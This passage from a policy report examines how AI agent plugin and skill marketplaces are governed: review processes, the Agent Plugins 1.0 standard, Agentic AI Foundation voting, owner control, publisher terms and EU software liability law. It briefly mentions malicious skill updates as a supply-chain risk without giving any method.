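5. It submits the whole change for review.

A program called a linter then checks the structure, naming, owner's entry and version number. Nobody can merge a change that fails, no matter who approved it. The platform team makes the final decision on whether a new plugin enters the marketplace.

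Updates go through a shorter process, in which any team can propose a change to any plugin and only the plugin's owners have to review it. This keeps the platform team from becoming a bottleneck, but nobody outside the owning team has to look at the change, and the linter checks its form without checking whether its instructions are dangerous. The Paperclip copies on skills.sh became malicious through a later change of this kind. AutoScout24 is better protected because its plugin authors are employees whom it can identify and discipline, although someone could still misuse a stolen employee account.

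The marketplace had 16 plugins in May 2026. Bermühler gives no figures on errors or security incidents, so the example is better evidence of how to divide the work than of how safe the result is. Other companies have built similar systems. According to Jones, in *Agent Skills*, engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills, and at Brainlabs people review employees' submissions before they reach anyone's agent.

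These arrangements meet several of Ostrom's principles, though they weren't designed to. Membership is clear, the reviewers use the plugins or work beside people who do, and a team whose plugin is too specialised for the shared marketplace can run its own. But the arrangements depend on employment, which a public registry can't copy.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves to each marketplace

A plugin written for one agent program used to need repackaging to work in another. Agent Plugins 1.0, published in August 2026, defines a common package format. Each plugin is a folder with a short file, plugin.json, that gives the plugin's name and the version of the standard it follows. Skills and MCP server settings each have their own fixed place. A program that supports the standard can load both, and it still loads the rest if one server fails to start.

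The Agent Plugins specification requires programs that load plugins to reject file paths that lead outside the plugin's folder, and it forbids publishers from putting passwords in the settings for remote servers. These rules do not confine a plugin's own program once it is running, or establish who made it. The author's name and e-mail address are optional, and a program may not reject a plugin merely because the address doesn't look real. The specification gives "acme.tools" as an example of a valid name, but a publisher needs no connection with a company called Acme to use it.

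*From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists the matters that the standard deliberately leaves to others. The table combines this list with what the related standards cover.

| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| What does a skill's folder contain? | The Agent Skills standard |
| How does an agent talk to a server? | The Model Context Protocol |
| How do skills and servers travel together? | Agent Plugins |
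| Who may publish, and what stays listed? | Each marketplace |
| Who made this plugin, and has anyone altered it? | Publishers, marketplaces and agent programs |
| What may the plugin do on the user's computer? | Each agent program |

*Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026), written by three Google employees, defends the omissions on the grounds that a code editor and a system managed by a large company have different obligations to their users. That argument is reasonable for permissions but less convincing for confirmed malware, which nobody wants. Two marketplaces can now carry the same plugin, but if one discovers malware in it, the standard provides no way to alert the other.

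Leaving distribution out also gives power to whoever makes the agent program. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced that one marketplace, Awesome Copilot, would be available by default in all three products. Users can add others, but many people never change a default. The standard's original steering committee had members from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel but not Anthropic, and Claude was not among the first compatible programs. AutoScout24 built its marketplace on Anthropic's plugin format, so the packages around its skills may need changing, though the skills themselves are portable.

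### Who votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

Until October 2026, Anthropic also controlled the Agent Skills standard. Anyone could use it, but GW OSPO pointed out in August that it had no technical charter, no release schedule and no formal process for other organisations to take part in decisions. On 22 October, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) lists the transferred assets as the name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the website's domain. At RubyGems, nobody had settled who held such assets, so one side could take them from the other.

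Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard, officially as individuals. One of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, works at Anthropic. The company has proposed a roadmap under which the standard would have numbered versions and a set procedure for suggesting changes, and skill authors and users would get advice on security. Such advice would help, but the foundation has not taken over any registry. Anthropic's announcement cites a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations, and Jones notes that these figures come from skills.sh, which Vercel still owns.

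Under the Agentic AI Foundation's terms for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, votes depend mainly on membership fees.

| Membership | Fee | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight members, now full) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected board seat, shared |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | May nominate people for committees |
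| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | No vote |

In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed people from Amazon Web Services, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg, and a Shopify executive representing the Gold members. The board appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to review projects applying to join. Anyone can watch its meetings, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported having 305 members by October. The newest included Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST, both as non-voting Associates.

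This arrangement is an improvement because it stops any one company from controlling the standard. It does much less for collective choice in Ostrom's sense. People who write or install skills can comment on proposals and contribute changes without joining, but they have no vote unless they work for a voting member. Individual maintainers make the technical decisions, so a large company can't simply buy a change to the format, although some of those maintainers may well be its employees.

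### Is an owner better at keeping a marketplace safe?

A marketplace's owner can hire reviewers, refuse whole categories of risky software and act on a report without a group decision. It also has a reputation to protect, and it is clear who is in charge, unlike at RubyGems. Anthropic's contract with publishers lets it require them to investigate reports of security flaws, which the MCP Registry can only encourage.

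But paid review misses a great deal. Google checks browser extensions before listing them in the Chrome Web Store. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that extensions containing malware had stayed there for an average of 380 days. Half of the extensions with known vulnerabilities were still available and unfixed two years after disclosure. The average covers only malware that was eventually identified, and some of those extensions may have been harmless at first. Even so, Google, with its wealth and full control of the store, left users exposed for far longer than PyPI usually takes to deal with a report.

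Owners can also use their control against competitors. In 2024 the European Commission fined Apple, which sold its own music-streaming service, more than €1.8 billion for stopping other streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Anthropic's terms would let it remove a rival's connector without explanation. This doesn't mean it has done so, but a publisher who suspected it would have little way to find out.

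It is hard for outsiders to judge whether removals are justified. Apple's 2022 App Store transparency report lists 186,195 apps removed, 18,412 appeals and 616 apps restored, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. As with PyPI's single restored project, these totals don't show whether Apple is usually right or its appeals are hard to win. An independent review of a random sample of removals could show how often Apple is right.

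How much harm a bad owner can do depends on whether users can go elsewhere. For years, most iPhone users could get apps only from Apple's App Store. Claude's users can add a server by its web address without going through the directory, and a company can add its own marketplace with one command. A publisher removed from Anthropic's directory is therefore harder to find but can still reach some users. This freedom lets some users install things that Anthropic would have refused, but it is worth protecting because it greatly reduces the harm done by the owner's mistakes. Users would lose some of it if agents began choosing connectors for them and considered only the official list.

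### What the terms disclaim

Anthropic's terms put most of the legal risk on publishers, who must guarantee that their software is lawful and that they have the rights to offer it. They also agree to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its losses if, for example, a user sues over harm the software caused. Anthropic accepts no liability to publishers for removing them. aah-stack's *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, a copy of Anthropic's plugin repository, carries a warning that Anthropic can't verify that plugins will work as intended or stay unchanged.

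An indemnity is useful against an established company but worth very little against a thief who gave a false name, in which case Anthropic would have to bear its own losses. A contract between Anthropic and a publisher also cannot take away rights that the law gives to a user who never signed it.

The EU's Digital Services Act also limits removals "for any reason". A service that hosts other people's content must generally give specific reasons when it removes something as illegal or against its terms, and platforms above a certain size must have a complaints process. If Anthropic's directory counts as such a service, a European publisher could demand an explanation even though the terms do not promise one.

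### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security duties for software and connected devices on the European market. The duties depend on a company's role and take effect in stages.

| Role | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, which markets a product under its own name | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
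| Manufacturer | Design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period | 11 December 2027 |
| Distributor, which supplies someone else's product commercially | Check that the product carries the required marking, and stop supplying it if it appears not to comply | 11 December 2027 |
| Open-source steward, which gives lasting support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems | 11 December 2027 |

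Only the reporting duty in the first row has begun. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours, even for products that were already on sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but stewards don't face them.

A company can be a manufacturer even if its plugin is free, as long as it supplies the plugin as part of its business. A hobbyist who shares a skill and makes no money from it generally doesn't have a manufacturer's duties. The Act defines software as computer code, so a skill written entirely in ordinary prose may not count as software. A remote MCP server is often an online service, and the Act covers such services mainly when they form part of a product from the same manufacturer.

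Most registry operators fall outside these roles. Under the Act's introductory text, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager does not put it on the market. An operator becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. That probably excludes PyPI, the MCP Registry and AutoScout24's marketplace, which serves only the company's staff. The position is less clear for companies that offer other people's plugins inside a product they sell, as Anthropic and GitHub do.

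A foundation may be a steward for software it supports without answering for everything in its registry. For example, the Python Software Foundation could have a steward's duties for Python but not for everything on PyPI. The Agentic AI Foundation might likewise be a steward for Goose, which it hosts. Agent Skills is a written standard, so it is less obviously a product.

Users who suffer harm will have another way to seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can't escape this liability by contract. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of personal data files, and excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy on their own. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside a business. Someone who lost passwords and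 cryptocurrency to a free skill would therefore get little help from the directive, even if they could find the publisher.
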